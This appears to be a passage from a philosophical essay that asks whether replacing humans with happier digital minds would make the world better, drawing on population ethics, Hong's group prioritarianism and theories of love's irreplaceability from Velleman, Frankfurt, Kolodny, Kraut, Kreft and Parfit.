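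Greaves finds a serious objection to every one of these theories. Philosophers have also proved that no theory can satisfy every condition in certain sets of attractive conditions, so an unwelcome implication does not by itself refute a view. She adds that nearly all of this work describes a world only by who exists and how well their lives go. Philosophers assume that other possible values, such as shared culture, are the same in the worlds they compare. That assumption is convenient, but it leaves out much of what people mean when they say community would be lost.

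### Replacing one person at a time

Under a principle Hong calls beneficent replacement, replacing a happy human in any population with ten digital minds always results in a better population, provided that each mind has a hundred times her well-being and that together they use no more resources than she did.

Suppose 100 humans, each with a well-being of 10, use all the resources in the universe. Replacing one human with ten digital minds leaves 99 humans and ten digital minds, and after a hundred such replacements there are 1,000 digital minds and no humans. If each population is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive, the world without humans is the best in the series. Anyone who wants to keep even one human has to find a replacement that does not improve the world.

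Most theories have no such step. Each replacement removes a life at 10 and adds ten lives at 1,000, so the total rises by 9,990, and the average rises too. If a prioritarian values each life at the square root of its well-being, each replacement removes about 3 and adds about 316. Hong points out that ignoring well-being above the human maximum would not help, since ten lives at that maximum are still better than one. With these numbers, a critical-level theorist could block the step only with a threshold above 1,110. That is higher than the digital minds' well-being, so every life in the example would make the world worse, and extinction would be an improvement.

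Strong person-affecting views block the step. On these views, one world is better than another only if somebody is better off in it, and Hong assumes that existing does not make the ten newcomers better off, since they would otherwise not have existed. But the two worlds cannot be equally good either. If they were, making one of the newcomers slightly happier would produce a world better than the original, although nobody in the original is better off in it. Hong concludes that a strong person-affecting theorist must call the worlds incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Greaves objects that widespread incomparability is implausible. If two possible futures contain entirely different people, and everyone is blissful in one and in agony in the other, the blissful future is plainly better.

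Hong thinks that if experts on population ethics called replacement obligatory, that could itself endanger humanity. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that a large fraction of the people who develop AI accept or lean heavily towards the goal of maximising total well-being.

### Why broken friendships do not change the result

Counting the losses to friends barely changes this arithmetic. Suppose Ben is one of the 100 humans and has three close friends, who each lose 2 units of well-being when ten digital minds replace him. The replacement removes Ben's 10 units and 6 of his friends' units but adds 10,000, so the total still rises by 9,984. To reverse the result, each friend would have to lose more than 3,330 units, and none had more than 10 to begin with.

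| How we value the population | Before | After, ignoring Ben's friends | After, if three friends lose 2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 10,990 | 10,984 |
| Average | 10 | 100.83 | 100.77 |
| Prioritarian (square roots) | 316 | 629 | 628 |
| Critical level of 5 | 500 | 10,445 | 10,439 |

Friendship makes one person's well-being depend on another's, but we can still add up well-being across people once we know how much each has. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define an additive view as one on which a world's value is a sum in which each individual's contribution depends only on her own well-being. The definition doesn't limit what affects that well-being, so Ruth's can depend on Ben, her other friends or the mood of her whole town.

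The 100 humans start with 1,000 units between them and end with none, so they lose exactly 1,000 over the whole series, even if the last few are desperately lonely and lose far more than 2 units each time a friend disappears. The digital minds end up with 1,000,000. Loneliness also makes the later steps easier to justify, because a human who has lost her friends has less well-being left to lose.

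The broken friendships matter more to some person-affecting theorists, who can say that replacing Ben makes Ruth worse off and nobody better off. But under Shiller's gradual replacement, the missing human was never born, so Ruth never knew them.

### Counting people and counting pairs

Someone might reply that friendships have value beyond what they contribute to each friend's well-being. Laitinen, for example, thinks good relationships enrich the universe. If so, we need to count them. When *n* people have *k* close friends each, there are *nk*/2 friendships, because each friendship involves two people.

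The first of three hypothetical populations has 1,000 humans with five close friends each. The second has 10,000 digital minds, the number that the same resources would support under Hong's ratio. Each has 33 close friends, the number who would fit into a week without sleep or work. The third has only 100 digital minds, all close friends with each other.

| What we count | 1,000 humans | 10,000 digital minds | Clique of 100 |
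|---|---|---|---|
| People who have close friends (*n*) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Pairs of friends (*nk*/2) | 2,500 | 165,000 | 4,950 |
| Diminishing returns for each person (*n*√*k*) | 2,236 | 57,446 | 995 |
| Diminishing returns for the world (√(*nk*/2)) | 50 | 406 | 70 |

Counting pairs of friends gives dense networks a higher total. The clique has almost twice as many friendships as the humans, with only a tenth as many members, and if all 10,000 digital minds somehow had time for each other, there would be nearly 50 million friendships. If we instead count people who have friends, large populations score higher and density makes no difference. If each extra friend adds less to a person's life than the one before, as seems likely, a large population with a moderate number of friends each does better than a small clique.

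If friendship has diminishing returns for the world as a whole, the digital advantage shrinks from 66 times to about eight, but the world with more friendships still comes out ahead. A ceiling, above which further friendships add nothing, would not favour humans either. Once digital friendships had reached the ceiling, human friendships would add nothing, and the comparison would depend on pleasure.

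These figures are much more precise than our judgements. Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, notes how hard it is to give friendship an exact value on the same scale as pleasure or knowledge. Anyone who agrees with Scanlon that producing friendships is a secondary part of valuing them will also doubt that the number of friendships matters much. Still, the large digital population comes out ahead whichever of the four methods we use, so an objector who accepts that friendships add up gains little by arguing over the method.

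### When the whole is worth more than its parts

Moore denied that we can always find the value of a whole by adding up the values of its parts. Raibley quotes his claim that the value of what he called an organic unity "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) gives Moore's first example. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, and so does consciousness by itself, but being conscious of a beautiful object is very valuable.

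Friendship is plausibly an organic unity. If Ruth and Ben each cared about a different stranger who never noticed, rather than about each other, the world would contain just as much affection but would seem to lack something good. This only makes each friendship worth more than the sum of its parts. We can still add the value of one friendship to that of another, and digital friendships would be organic unities too. To resist premise 4, someone has to apply Moore's idea to whole populations.

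Rejecting additive views is not enough by itself to avoid their conclusions. Tarsney and Thomas prove that many non-additive views give nearly the same verdicts as additive ones when there is a large enough background population, meaning beings whom the choice does not affect, such as past people and animals. In one of their examples, we can either raise the well-being of ten billion people from 1 to 2 or create new people at 1.5. If nobody else has ever lived, the average view implies that we should help the ten billion, however many new people we could create. But if there have also been a vast number of animals whose well-being averaged zero, creating enough new people raises the overall average more, so the average view gives the same verdict as the total view. These results apply to theories on which only the number of beings at each level of well-being matters, and not to theories on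 which the kinds of lives matter too.

In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) defends a holistic view of this sort and is sympathetic to a diversity principle, which says that the less distinct things are, the less they count. This principle helps explain why the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant, since we imagine the same bland life repeated billions of times. The conclusion is easier to accept if each modest life contributes something distinctive.

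The principle also applies to software. Chappell asks you to imagine being a digital person who is about to be copied into 100 futures. Ninety-five of them are identical, and the other five differ from those and from each other. If you would rather improve the five distinct futures than the one shared by 95 copies, you are strongly committed to the diversity principle. On that principle, a billion exact copies of Ines and Otto's friendship might be worth little more than one. But discounting copies also implies, as Chappell acknowledges, that torturing a billion exact duplicates might be no worse than torturing one. He replies that our horror at this comes from ordinary cases, in which victims have different memories and thoughts. This reply is not very reassuring, since each duplicate would suffer whether or not the others existed.

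A designer could avoid most of the discount by giving digital minds different characters and letting them live different lives. Holism can also count against humans. Chappell borrows an example from Hurka, who suggested that adding mediocre paintings to a collection of masterpieces may make the collection worse. If digital friendships were as deep and long as Shulman and Bostrom imagine, adding human friendships might make the whole worse in the same way. Hong draws a similar conclusion about Hurka's variable value theory, which resembles the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Once there were enough very happy digital minds, the theory would count against adding humans even if they required no resources.

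### What additivity rules out

In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends addition by arguing that when it seems to fail, we have only left something off the list of values. He likes cycling and music, but not together, because he also cares about being able to concentrate. An additive theorist could treat humanity's last friendships the same way. If they seem to matter more than a billion others, the theorist can include variety, or the survival of human friendship, in the list and still sum the values.

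Elsewhere, Schwarz describes Campbell Brown's argument that the additivity of value is not a substantive assumption. Brown argues that only the values of whole worlds matter in the end, because what we should do depends on our reasons taken together. Whatever value we give a whole world, we can find values for its parts that add up to that total.

Brown's argument works because it lets us choose what to count as a part and what each part is worth. The additive views that Tarsney and Thomas define are much more restrictive, since they count only individual lives as parts and measure each one only by its well-being. A defender of humanity can therefore accept addition, but she needs to show that something besides individual well-being belongs in the sum and that digital minds could not provide it.

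### Fairness between groups

Hong's group prioritarianism puts groups into the sum. We first add up the well-being within each group. We then apply a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, and add the results:

*O* = *g*(*D*) + *g*(*H*)

*D* is the total well-being of digital minds, *H* is the total well-being of humans, *g* is the concave function, and *O* is the value of the world. When digital minds already have a great deal of well-being, one more unit for humans can add more to *O* than many more units for digital minds. At that point, beneficent replacement is false.

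Hong motivates the theory with cases in which fairness between groups seems to matter. A nature reserve would give 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each per year. A shopping mall would give 1,000 humans one extra unit each but wipe out the bears by destroying their habitat. The mall produces 1,000 units and the reserve only 500, yet many people would choose the reserve. When two equally qualified and equally well-off people apply for the same job, it may seem better to give it to the one from a historically marginalised group. Reparations may seem right even after an oppressed group has caught up with its oppressors. Someone who values biodiversity and justice for their own sake can accept all these judgements without Hong's theory. The theory will appeal mostly to people who think that only well-being makes a world good, and Hong wants to give them a reason to side with humanity too.

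The protection it offers depends heavily on *g*. Suppose digital minds get 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources. If *g* is the square root, the best division gives digital minds about 99.9% of all resources and humans 0.1%, and giving digital minds everything would be only about 0.05% worse. If *g* is the natural logarithm, which flattens out faster, the best division is about half each. Hong does not choose between the two functions.

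The theory's implications also depend on how we divide beings into groups. If every individual were a separate group, the theory would become ordinary prioritarianism, and if all minds formed one group, it would become something like the total view, both of which favour replacement. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are usually those that explain large differences in well-being, and humans and digital minds would be such groups. But he also thinks we have to consult our judgements about fair distribution to decide which groups count. This makes the theory less useful in an argument with a successionist, who does not accept that humanity deserves a separate share.

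Creating new groups raises a further problem. Suppose a single group has 1,000 units of well-being, and we split it in two by slightly oppressing bald people. With the square root, the value of the world would rise from about 32 to almost 45, which is absurd. To avoid this, Hong holds that worlds with different groups are incomparable, so creating digital minds does not make the world better. Once they exist, both groups will have existed whatever happens next, so we can compare a future that keeps humanity with one that does not, and the future without humanity is worse. Hong admits that this rule also has the unsavoury result that forming a new group through oppression would not make the world worse.

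Friendship has no special place in this theory. A human population of contented hermits would have the same claim as an equally happy population of devoted friends. We could instead define groups by their relationships, so each community counted as one group. But if humans and digital minds became friends and neighbours, they might form a single community, and humans would lose the separate share that was supposed to protect them.

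### A small remnant or a new kind of community

Views that value variety or fairness between groups give reason to keep some humans, but perhaps not many. Under the square-root rule, the human share shrinks as digital minds become more efficient. If they got a million times as much from the same resources, the best division would leave humans with 0.0001% of the resources. Variety may require little more. A few hundred people could keep human friendship going, and a few million could probably preserve several languages and religions. Beyond some point, more people would mostly add friendships of a kind the world already had, and the principle that discounts digital copies would discount these too, though less steeply.

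Digital minds might also add more variety than humans do, because some of them may be very unlike each other and could form very different communities. Friends might share memories directly or spend centuries on a single conversation. If resources could support only one more community, someone who cared about variety might choose a digital one over another human town.

Hong considers a version of beneficent replacement in which each human is replaced by ten digital minds from a new group. Under his rule, these replacements would make the world neither better nor worse. He thinks the case hardly matters, because putting every new mind in a different group would require us to treat each group completely differently in social life. But a successionist would need only one new kind of digital community to replace humanity. The resulting world would contain a different set of groups, so under his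 rule Hong could not call it worse.

Variety gives us a reason to add new communities without removing old ones, at least while there are resources for both. We might also favour human communities because they are ours or because they already exist, but those reasons do not depend on how much variety the world contains.

### Dividing the resources

Variety seems to require a small share of resources, close to the 0.01% that Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would leave to humans. Hong's formula yields the same division if *g* is the square root and digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient as humans. The match depends on both assumptions.

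If digital minds made the economy 10,000 times bigger, a 0.01% share would equal everything humanity has today. Relational goods such as friendship make that share more attractive to people, since these goods require few resources. Even a rich person has time for only about five close friends, so people would gain hardly any friendship by holding out for a larger share.

Someone who wants to maximise total well-being also has a practical reason to accept the division. If she demanded everything for digital minds, humans might resist and keep everything, which by her standard would be almost worthless. With a 1% chance of that, demanding everything would achieve about 99% of the best outcome on average, while the division would guarantee 99.99%. She should prefer the division whenever the chance of losing everything exceeded about 1 in 10,000.

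Moral uncertainty gives the division less support than it first seems to, because being unsure which population axiology is right does not always favour giving something to each side. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord show that if we choose whatever has the highest expected moral value, then as the number of lives at stake grows, we are pushed towards whatever the total and critical-level views favour, even if we think those views are probably false. A small chance that trillions of extra lives matter can outweigh a large chance that they do not. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some ways of handling uncertainty would give everything to digital minds. They find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans, which means handling uncertainty in some other way.

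Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether humans would deserve this privilege. They compare it to the protection many societies give to minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. Humans might also appeal to community, since people and states commonly help members of their own communities before strangers. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar claims to justify oppressing many human groups. They add that the appeal would not exclude digital minds who had become part of our social lives as advisers, assistants or factory workers, and who might be closer to us than people on the other side of the world.

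The division sets humans' share of resources but not how many humans would live on it. The same 0.01% might support ten billion people in comfort or ten thousand in great luxury. People in either population could have close friends, but only the larger one could sustain most of today's languages, religions and cities.

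## Why a loved person cannot be exchanged for a better one

Premise 5 is false if existing bonds outweigh our reason to create a digital world, even if that world would be better than ours. People don't usually give up those they love when they meet someone better. Few parents would exchange their daughter for a kinder one. If parents are right to refuse such an exchange, people may also be right to refuse a better world when creating it would mean losing their friends and families.

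### The trading-up problem

It is hard to explain why the parents are right. Bovens (2018), in *What Is this Thing Called Love?*, compares loving a person with liking a brand of chocolate. Someone who likes a brand for its velvety texture and hazelnut aroma will gladly switch to one that has more of both, and nobody will conclude that she never liked the first. But if she loves a man because he is witty, charming and intelligent, and just as gladly leaves him for someone who is more so in all three respects, we will doubt that she loved the first man at all.

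If a person's qualities are the reason for loving him, anyone with more of those qualities should be a better person to love. Philosophers call this the trading-up problem. On this view, the loved person would be fungible, meaning that a substitute of equal value could replace him without loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of money, since nobody loses anything by exchanging a ten-dollar bill for two fives.

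Designers could make digital minds wittier, kinder and more loyal than any human. If love responds only to qualities, it gives people a reason to prefer these replacements, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that love will protect humanity.

### Loving people for their qualities

Some philosophers have accepted that we love a person's qualities rather than the person. Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* discusses Plato's *Symposium*, in which the priestess Diotima teaches that a lover should start with one beautiful body, realise that others are just as beautiful, and become less attached to the first. He then learns to love beautiful souls, then the sciences, and finally the good itself. Pascal argued, more bleakly, that smallpox can destroy a woman's beauty without destroying her, so a man who stops loving her when she catches it loved only her beauty. He thought the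 same was true of every quality a person could lose, and concluded that "we never love anyone, but only qualities".

Modern defenders of the view that we love people for their qualities often separate the reason for love from its object. A woman may love a man because he is funny, but she loves the man, not his jokes. This answers Pascal but doesn't solve the trading-up problem. Kreft (2022), in *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love*, objects that the man's humour would still have to explain why the woman won't exchange him for someone funnier, and it can't. Another reply is that good qualities make love reasonable without requiring it, so staying with him is never irrational. Kreft answers that leaving would then be just as reasonable, but being willing to leave for someone with better qualities seems incompatible with love.

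Basing love on deeper qualities does not help much either, because those can also be lost. Bovens points out that depression can leave little of the character someone fell in love with. Very specific qualities have the same problem. If a man loves his wife for the particular way she skis, even an Olympic champion could not replace her, but he would lose that reason for loving her if torn ligaments stopped her from skiing that way.

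In *Love, Reasons, and Replaceability*, Díez and Iacona (2021) defend the view that a person's qualities are reasons to love them, and question how much the intuition against trading up shows. In an example they take from Peter Goldie, James loves Mary and then meets Rose, who is more elegant, charming and intelligent. Goldie thinks there would be something wrong with James's love if he changed his affections for those reasons. Díez and Iacona suspect that we are judging James's loyalty to Mary, which is a separate question from whether he has reasons to love Rose. They accept that a reason to love one person does not always carry over to someone similar, but not that changing one's affections is always unreasonable. This is a fair point about courtship, since people do sometimes leave one partner for another they find more attractive, but it is much less convincing about parents and children.

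### The value of a person

David Velleman avoids the comparison by adopting Kant's distinction between price and dignity. We can compare things that have a price and exchange them for equivalents, but every person has a dignity that makes such comparisons meaningless. In Velleman's view, respect is the least that this dignity requires of us. Love is a fuller response to the same value, which he thinks makes people drop their emotional defences and which nobody can demand. A wittier man has no more dignity than a duller one, so nobody can exchange a loved person for a better one.

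Everyone has this value, so it does not by itself explain why people love only a few of those they meet. Velleman answers that some people express their dignity in ways that happen to move us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this identifies a cause for loving one person rather than another, but not a reason, although people think they can love for better or worse reasons.

Kreft doubts that Velleman can explain grief. If a lover sees the value that other people merely acknowledge, then a bereaved lover is like someone who watches a car crash, and other people are like those who read about it. But Kreft thinks a bereaved lover is more like someone who was in the car.

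Velleman's theory also supports the case for keeping humanity less strongly than it might seem to. He bases dignity on the capacity to act for reasons, which digital minds could share. Lord (2026) explains in *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses* that Velleman does not think love itself justifies favouring the people we love, although other things may.

### Reasons that come from love or from a shared past

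Harry Frankfurt thinks, contrary to the usual view, that people have reasons because they love, and do not need reasons to love. A mother cares about her daughter's life and happiness as ends in themselves, and this gives her reasons to feed and protect the girl, whatever other children are like. People willingly replace things they value only as means, such as a broken kettle, but nothing can substitute for what they value as an end in itself.

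This view simply explains why lovers don't exchange the person they love for a better one, but it makes the reason depend entirely on the lover's state of mind. A mother who stopped caring about her child would have only other kinds of reasons not to exchange the child. Lord objects that if nothing can justify love, nobody is worthy of it, however good they are.

Niko Kolodny argues that relationships justify love. He holds that loving someone involves believing that one has a valuable kind of relationship with her, such as friendship or parenthood. A wittier stranger can't take a friend's place, because one has no friendship with the stranger. Nozick gave a related answer. He thought that lovers form a "we" that becomes part of each of them, so replacing a partner with someone better would destroy part of oneself. Neera Badhwar replied that this sounds more like addiction than love, because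 it implies that a lover could never leave, whatever the other person became.

Kreft tests Kolodny's theory on parents who lose a child and later have another. Their relationship with the second child is just as valuable, so on his theory it should make up for the loss, as a new copy of a lost book often does. But nobody expects the parents to stop grieving, or thinks them irrational if they don't. Kolodny could reply that they value their relationship with that particular child, and not merely a relationship of that kind. But the natural explanation of why that relationship was special is that the first child was in it, which suggests that the child matters more fundamentally than the relationship. Díez and Iacona add that unrequited love can be justified, even though the lover has no relationship with the person he loves.

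### Love and proper names

In 1986 Robert Kraut compared love to a proper name, and *Love and History* (Grau 2010) defends the comparison. According to an older theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description that the speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke argued that many names don't work like this. In Grau's example, someone's only belief about the singer Chubby Checker is the false one that he wrote "The Twist". The song's real author fits her description better, but she still refers to Checker when she uses his name, because the history of the name leads back to Checker.

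Kraut thinks love attaches to people much as names do. Ruth may have first liked Ben because he was funny, but her love is now for Ben, and it does not pass to a funnier man. Love can still end, just as names can fall out of use, and Kraut accepts that every love has its limits. This leaves room for a case Díez and Iacona describe, in which a woman's boyfriend begins to spend every night playing video games with his friends. He is still the same individual, but if she stops loving him, she seems to have a reason.

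The comparison describes how people love but doesn't show that loving this way is reasonable. Grau replies that attachment to particular people is so basic that it needs no further justification. He compares it to self-concern. A woman who wants to survive can't say why she should survive rather than someone just like her, but that doesn't make her irrational. Grau also cites Mark Johnston's observation that the concern for the world to go better has no further justification either.

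Johnston's point helps answer successionists who ask parents to justify caring more about their own children than about the total amount of love in the world. Those successionists can't justify their own concern for the total in the way they ask parents to justify their concern for their children. So parents don't have to defend that concern by showing that it makes the world better, though this doesn't settle what anyone should do when the two concerns conflict.

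### Mixed views

More recent theories combine these ideas, usually because each idea seems to explain only part of love. Wong argues in *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love* that theories based on qualities or bare personhood cannot explain both why people love some individuals and not others, and why love survives change.

Lord describes a couple, Italo and Ifrah, who are deeply in love when young. Ifrah would reasonably be annoyed to learn that Italo's only reason for loving her was that she was a person, since the same is true of her rivals. But when Italo grows old and becomes secretive, irritable and reckless, it would be monstrous to forbid her to go on loving him. To account for both judgements, Lord compares dignity to colour. Every red thing is some particular shade of red, and every person has dignity in a particular way, through her own qualities. Those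 qualities give others reasons to love her, and Italo remains lovable because he still has dignity after his qualities change. This explains why Ifrah may stay with Italo, but not why she should not leave him for someone with more attractive qualities. Lord brings in further considerations to justify that partiality.

Naar holds in *The possibility of fitting love* that the reasons for loving someone are qualities she shows within a relationship. A husband has known his wife's kindness for twenty years, while he has only heard about a stranger's. But Díez and Iacona point out that someone in a different relationship would experience the other person's qualities in the same way, so the husband could get to know the stranger's kindness too. Naar's theory therefore gives him a reason not to switch today, but if he did switch, he would eventually have the same kind of reason to stay with his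 new wife.

Bagley, in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*, concludes that there are several kinds of love because there are several ways to value someone as a particular individual. This seems more likely to be right than a single theory of love for spouses, newborn babies and bad-tempered uncles. Premise 5 depends on what these theories show if they succeed, whichever of them is best.

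### Three meanings of "irreplaceable"

People sometimes call someone irreplaceable because nobody else could play her role. A village may have only one doctor, and a family may have only one member who can keep the peace at dinner. This kind of irreplaceability usually depends on luck, since a better doctor could arrive next week. Digital minds would threaten it more than any other kind, because engineers could build them to perform most roles better than we do.

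People are irreplaceable in another way to those who love them, because nobody else could be the object of that love. A widow may remarry and love her second husband just as much, but her love for him is a new love, and she can still miss her first husband. Most of the theories try to explain this, and Frankfurt, Kolodny and Kraut all explain why Ruth's love for Ben does not simply move to a better candidate.

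Someone may also be irreplaceable to the world, meaning that nothing could make up for losing her. Kreft thinks many of us believe this about every person. When a stranger dies, we don't grieve as her husband does, but we would be disturbed if someone said an equally good person could replace her. Velleman's idea of dignity supports this belief most directly.

Someone who is irreplaceable to those who love them is not necessarily irreplaceable to the world, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a girl refuses to exchange her threadbare toy rabbit for a new one. No other rabbit could be the object of her affection, and it would be cruel to take it from her. Her refusal shows what the rabbit means to her, which the philosopher G. A. Cohen called personal value, but it does not show that the world would be poorer without the rabbit. Children matter far more than toys, but the same distinction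 applies. We cannot infer from Ruth's love for Ben whether a world without him, but with a thousand happy digital friendships, would be worse.

People are irreplaceable to those who love them, but this does not by itself block the replacement argument. A defender of humanity needs to show either that people are irreplaceable to the world or that those who love them have strong agent-relative reasons not to give them up.

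The claim about the world helps the defender less than it seems to, because a gain can outweigh a loss without making up for it. If a helicopter pilot died rescuing five children from a flood, nobody would tell his widow that the children make up for her husband, yet most people would think it better that he went. To block replacement, the defender would have to say that no gain could outweigh the loss of a single person. A city that accepted this could never build a bridge if a worker was likely to die building it.

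Someone who holds Velleman's view might say that we cannot compare humanity with the digital minds that would replace it, because the exchange loses one incomparable value and gains another. A successionist then could not call the exchange an improvement in terms of dignity, but a defender of humanity could not call it a loss overall either, and might have to judge it by how happy each population would be.

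### The exchanged child

Agent-relative reasons are more promising. Kreft imagines that someone offers to exchange a small child, Ada, for another child, Eva. Eva has everything Ada's parents value in Ada, and she also sleeps better. Ada is too young to realise what is happening and would flourish in a new family. The offer would be more tempting if Eva were also going to grow up happier and kinder than Ada.

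Parents who loved Ada would refuse to exchange her for a better child. Kreft adds that if they accepted in a moment of confusion, they would later feel guilty towards Ada, even if they learned that she was better off, because they had compared her with another child and treated her as replaceable. If they had given her up for her own sake, they might have been heartbroken, but they need not have felt guilty.

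Kreft tests the theories by whether they can explain this guilt. On Frankfurt's theory, the parents acted against their own ends, so they wronged at most themselves. On Kolodny's, they ended a valuable relationship for a bad reason, but this does not explain what was especially wrong with treating Ada as replaceable. Velleman can explain the guilt, since he thinks comparing people in this way fails to appreciate their dignity. Kreft keeps that part of his view and adds that love is a desire for an open-ended "deep conversation" with a particular person, which can be wordless, as when a parent throws a baby in the air and catches her. On this view, parents who lose Ada lose someone they want, not just someone whose value they recognise.

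Even if Kreft's theory is wrong, the case is helpful because nobody dies in it. Ada is alive and well with another family, so the world has not lost her. Her parents' reason to refuse the exchange therefore cannot be that she is irreplaceable to the world. Everyone might even be happier after the exchange. Their reason is that they love Ada and she is their daughter. An adoption officer placing both girls at birth, before anyone had grown attached to either, would not have that reason and could rightly consider only which home would suit each girl.

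### The two families

Suppose a university housing officer has one free room, next door to a student called Lena, and the choice of who gets it will determine which of two families ever exists. If Tom gets the room, he and Lena will marry and have two children. If Luis gets it, he and Lena will marry and have two different children, who will be happier and kinder. The man who does not get the room will be just as content elsewhere. The officer knows all this, but she has never met any of them, and Lena has not met either man.

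Whichever family comes to exist, its members will be irreplaceable to each other. If Lena marries Tom, she will not want to exchange their children for the ones she could have had with Luis, and she will be right. The same would be true if she married Luis, so the officer cannot use this fact to choose between the families. The officer also has no bond with any of the four possible children, so she has no agent-relative reason to prefer either pair. It seems reasonable for her to choose the happier family, and it is hard to see what Tom's children could hold against her, since they would never exist.

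Lena's later refusal does not show that the officer made a mistake. Lena can accept that her children with Luis would have been happier and still be glad she had the children she did. Her reason to keep them began when she came to love them, so nobody had that reason when the officer assigned the room.

Suppose a planner has enough energy to support one new household, either a human couple and their future children or a larger group of digital friends. If neither household exists yet, love for particular people gives her no reason to choose the humans. She might have other reasons, such as loyalty to her own species, but those do not depend on anyone being irreplaceable to the people who love them.

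### Whom these reasons protect

The irreplaceability of loved ones is not a reason to favour humans as such, because digital minds will also be irreplaceable to each other if they can love at all. Once Ines and Otto, two digital minds, have lived together for years, Ines will have as much reason to refuse a better companion as Ruth has to refuse a better friend than Ben. If someone proposed to delete Otto and use his hardware for a happier mind, Ines could make the same objection as a human wife.

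According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kieran Setiya thinks that another being's humanity, rather than her capacity to reason, justifies loving her. This includes humans who lack the capacity that Velleman's theory requires. But Setiya's theory does not necessarily favour humans, because in Lord's summary he holds that being human is enough for dignity, which leaves open whether other beings could have it in some other way.

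The other limit is that love protects only people whom someone already loves. These reasons don't protect an old man without friends or family, although it would be just as wrong to kill him and give his home to someone happier. The case for protecting him has to rest on his own interests and rights, or on his being irreplaceable to the world. The reasons also don't cover people who don't exist yet, because no one can love them as particular individuals. This matters a great deal for Shiller's gradual replacement, since a couple who decide against a third child do not give up anyone they love.

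People who do love someone, though, have real reasons not to exchange that person, and those reasons don't disappear when the benefits of the exchange grow. Suppose that exchanging Ada for Eva would save a thousand other children from a fatal disease. Ada's parents might decide that they had to agree, and on Hurka's account, in which a loved person's good simply has extra weight from the lover's point of view, enough benefits to strangers would justify it. But the thousand children would not replace Ada as two five-dollar bills replace a ten. Her parents would still have reason to grieve, and to want to know how she was, so their reason to keep her would have been outweighed at most, not cancelled. If a successionist tells Ada's parents that a digital world would contain far more love, they can believe this and still have a reason not to give her up.

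## Love for beings that can be copied

Ada's parents can refuse to exchange her for Eva because Eva is a different child. If someone offered them an exact copy of Ada, with all her memories and habits, it would be harder to say what they were refusing. Nobody can copy a human child this way, but software is easy to copy. Anyone who loved a digital mind, including another digital mind, might have to decide whether a replica, a restored backup or an updated version was still the mind they loved.

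### Loving a token or a type

Philosophers distinguish a type from its tokens. Three paperback copies of *Middlemarch* are three tokens of one type. Someone who loves the novel loves the type, so if she leaves her copy on a train, she loses only the price of another. But if her grandmother carried that copy through a war, she may love the token itself, and an identical paperback won't replace it.

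Bernard Williams applied the distinction to people in "Are Persons Bodies?". He thought personal identity depends on the body, while Anthony Quinton thought it depends on the mind. According to Pomona College's *Reading Williams* (1999), each thought his own theory best explained why it makes sense to care about particular people. Williams imagined a world with many replicas of a woman called Mary Smith. A man there might love her as people love an opera, and visit whichever Mary Smith lived nearby, just as an opera lover puts up with a poor local production. Williams thought our idea of love would start to break down in such a world.

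Parfit (1984) replied to Williams in a section of *Reasons and Persons* called "Am I a Token or a Type?". He agreed with Williams about many replicas living at once, but not about a single replica that takes over from the original. In Parfit's example, which Milligan discusses in *The Duplication of Love's Reasons*, everyone over 30 in an imaginary community steps into a machine once a year. The machine destroys their bodies and builds healthier replicas with the same apparent memories. A newcomer falls in love with Mary Smith, who then uses the machine for the first time. Parfit claims that the newcomer would love her replica and ought to, though not as a moral duty.

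*What Matters in Love* (2018) objects that Parfit did not fully appreciate how much Williams's claim was about love. The objection has some force, because if the newcomer would be just as content with any of a hundred Mary Smiths, he loves a type, even if only one of them exists. Gilead (2014), in *We Are Not Replicable*, rejects the whole example, arguing that each person is singular and impossible to replicate. Digital minds are a hard case for this view, since anyone with the right file could start a second mind exactly like the first.

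### Three ways to copy a friend

Mara and Paul, the digital minds who have been friends for ten years, can serve as a test. Paul once slowed himself down for a month so that Mara could keep running. Suppose one of these things happens:

1. A fault destroys Paul, and an engineer starts one exact replica from a backup.
2. A fault destroys Paul, and the engineer starts two exact replicas.
3. Paul is unharmed, and the engineer starts a replica beside him.

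The theories of love from the previous section give different answers about whom Mara then has reason to love.

| Theory | One replica | Two replicas | Paul and a replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love responds to qualities | The replica | Both equally | Both equally |
| Love responds to a person's dignity (Velleman) | The replica | Both, and neither can substitute for the other | Both, and neither can substitute for the other |
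| Love creates its own reasons (Frankfurt) | The replica, if she loves him | Whichever she loves | Whichever she loves |
| Relationships justify love (Kolodny) | The replica, if he continues the friendship | Both, if both continue it | Paul, and the replica once they are friends |
| Love attaches as a name does (Kraut) | The replica, if he counts as Paul | Unclear, since "Paul" no longer picks out one person | Paul |

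The theory based on qualities is least convincing when Paul is unharmed. It implies that Mara has no more reason to care about him than about a replica that started this morning, even though only Paul made the sacrifice.

Parfit would agree that Paul and the replica are two people. He distinguishes being exactly alike from being the same thing. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, and if someone paints one red, it is still the same ball. In his best-known story, a scanner on Earth sends a traveller's blueprint to Mars, where a machine builds a replica. The scanner leaves the traveller alive but with a fatally damaged heart. The two men talk by video, and the replica promises to look after the traveller's children and finish his book, and says that he loves the traveller's wife. Parfit thinks they are clearly different people, since neither feels it when someone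 pinches the other.

Parfit takes a different view when the original no longer exists. If we know that a replica has the original's character and apparent memories, and that these came from the original by a reliable route, he thinks there is nothing more to discover about whether the replica is the same person. He compares this to a club that closes and later reopens with the same name and rules. People who call it the same club and people who call it a new one don't disagree about anything that happened. He argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

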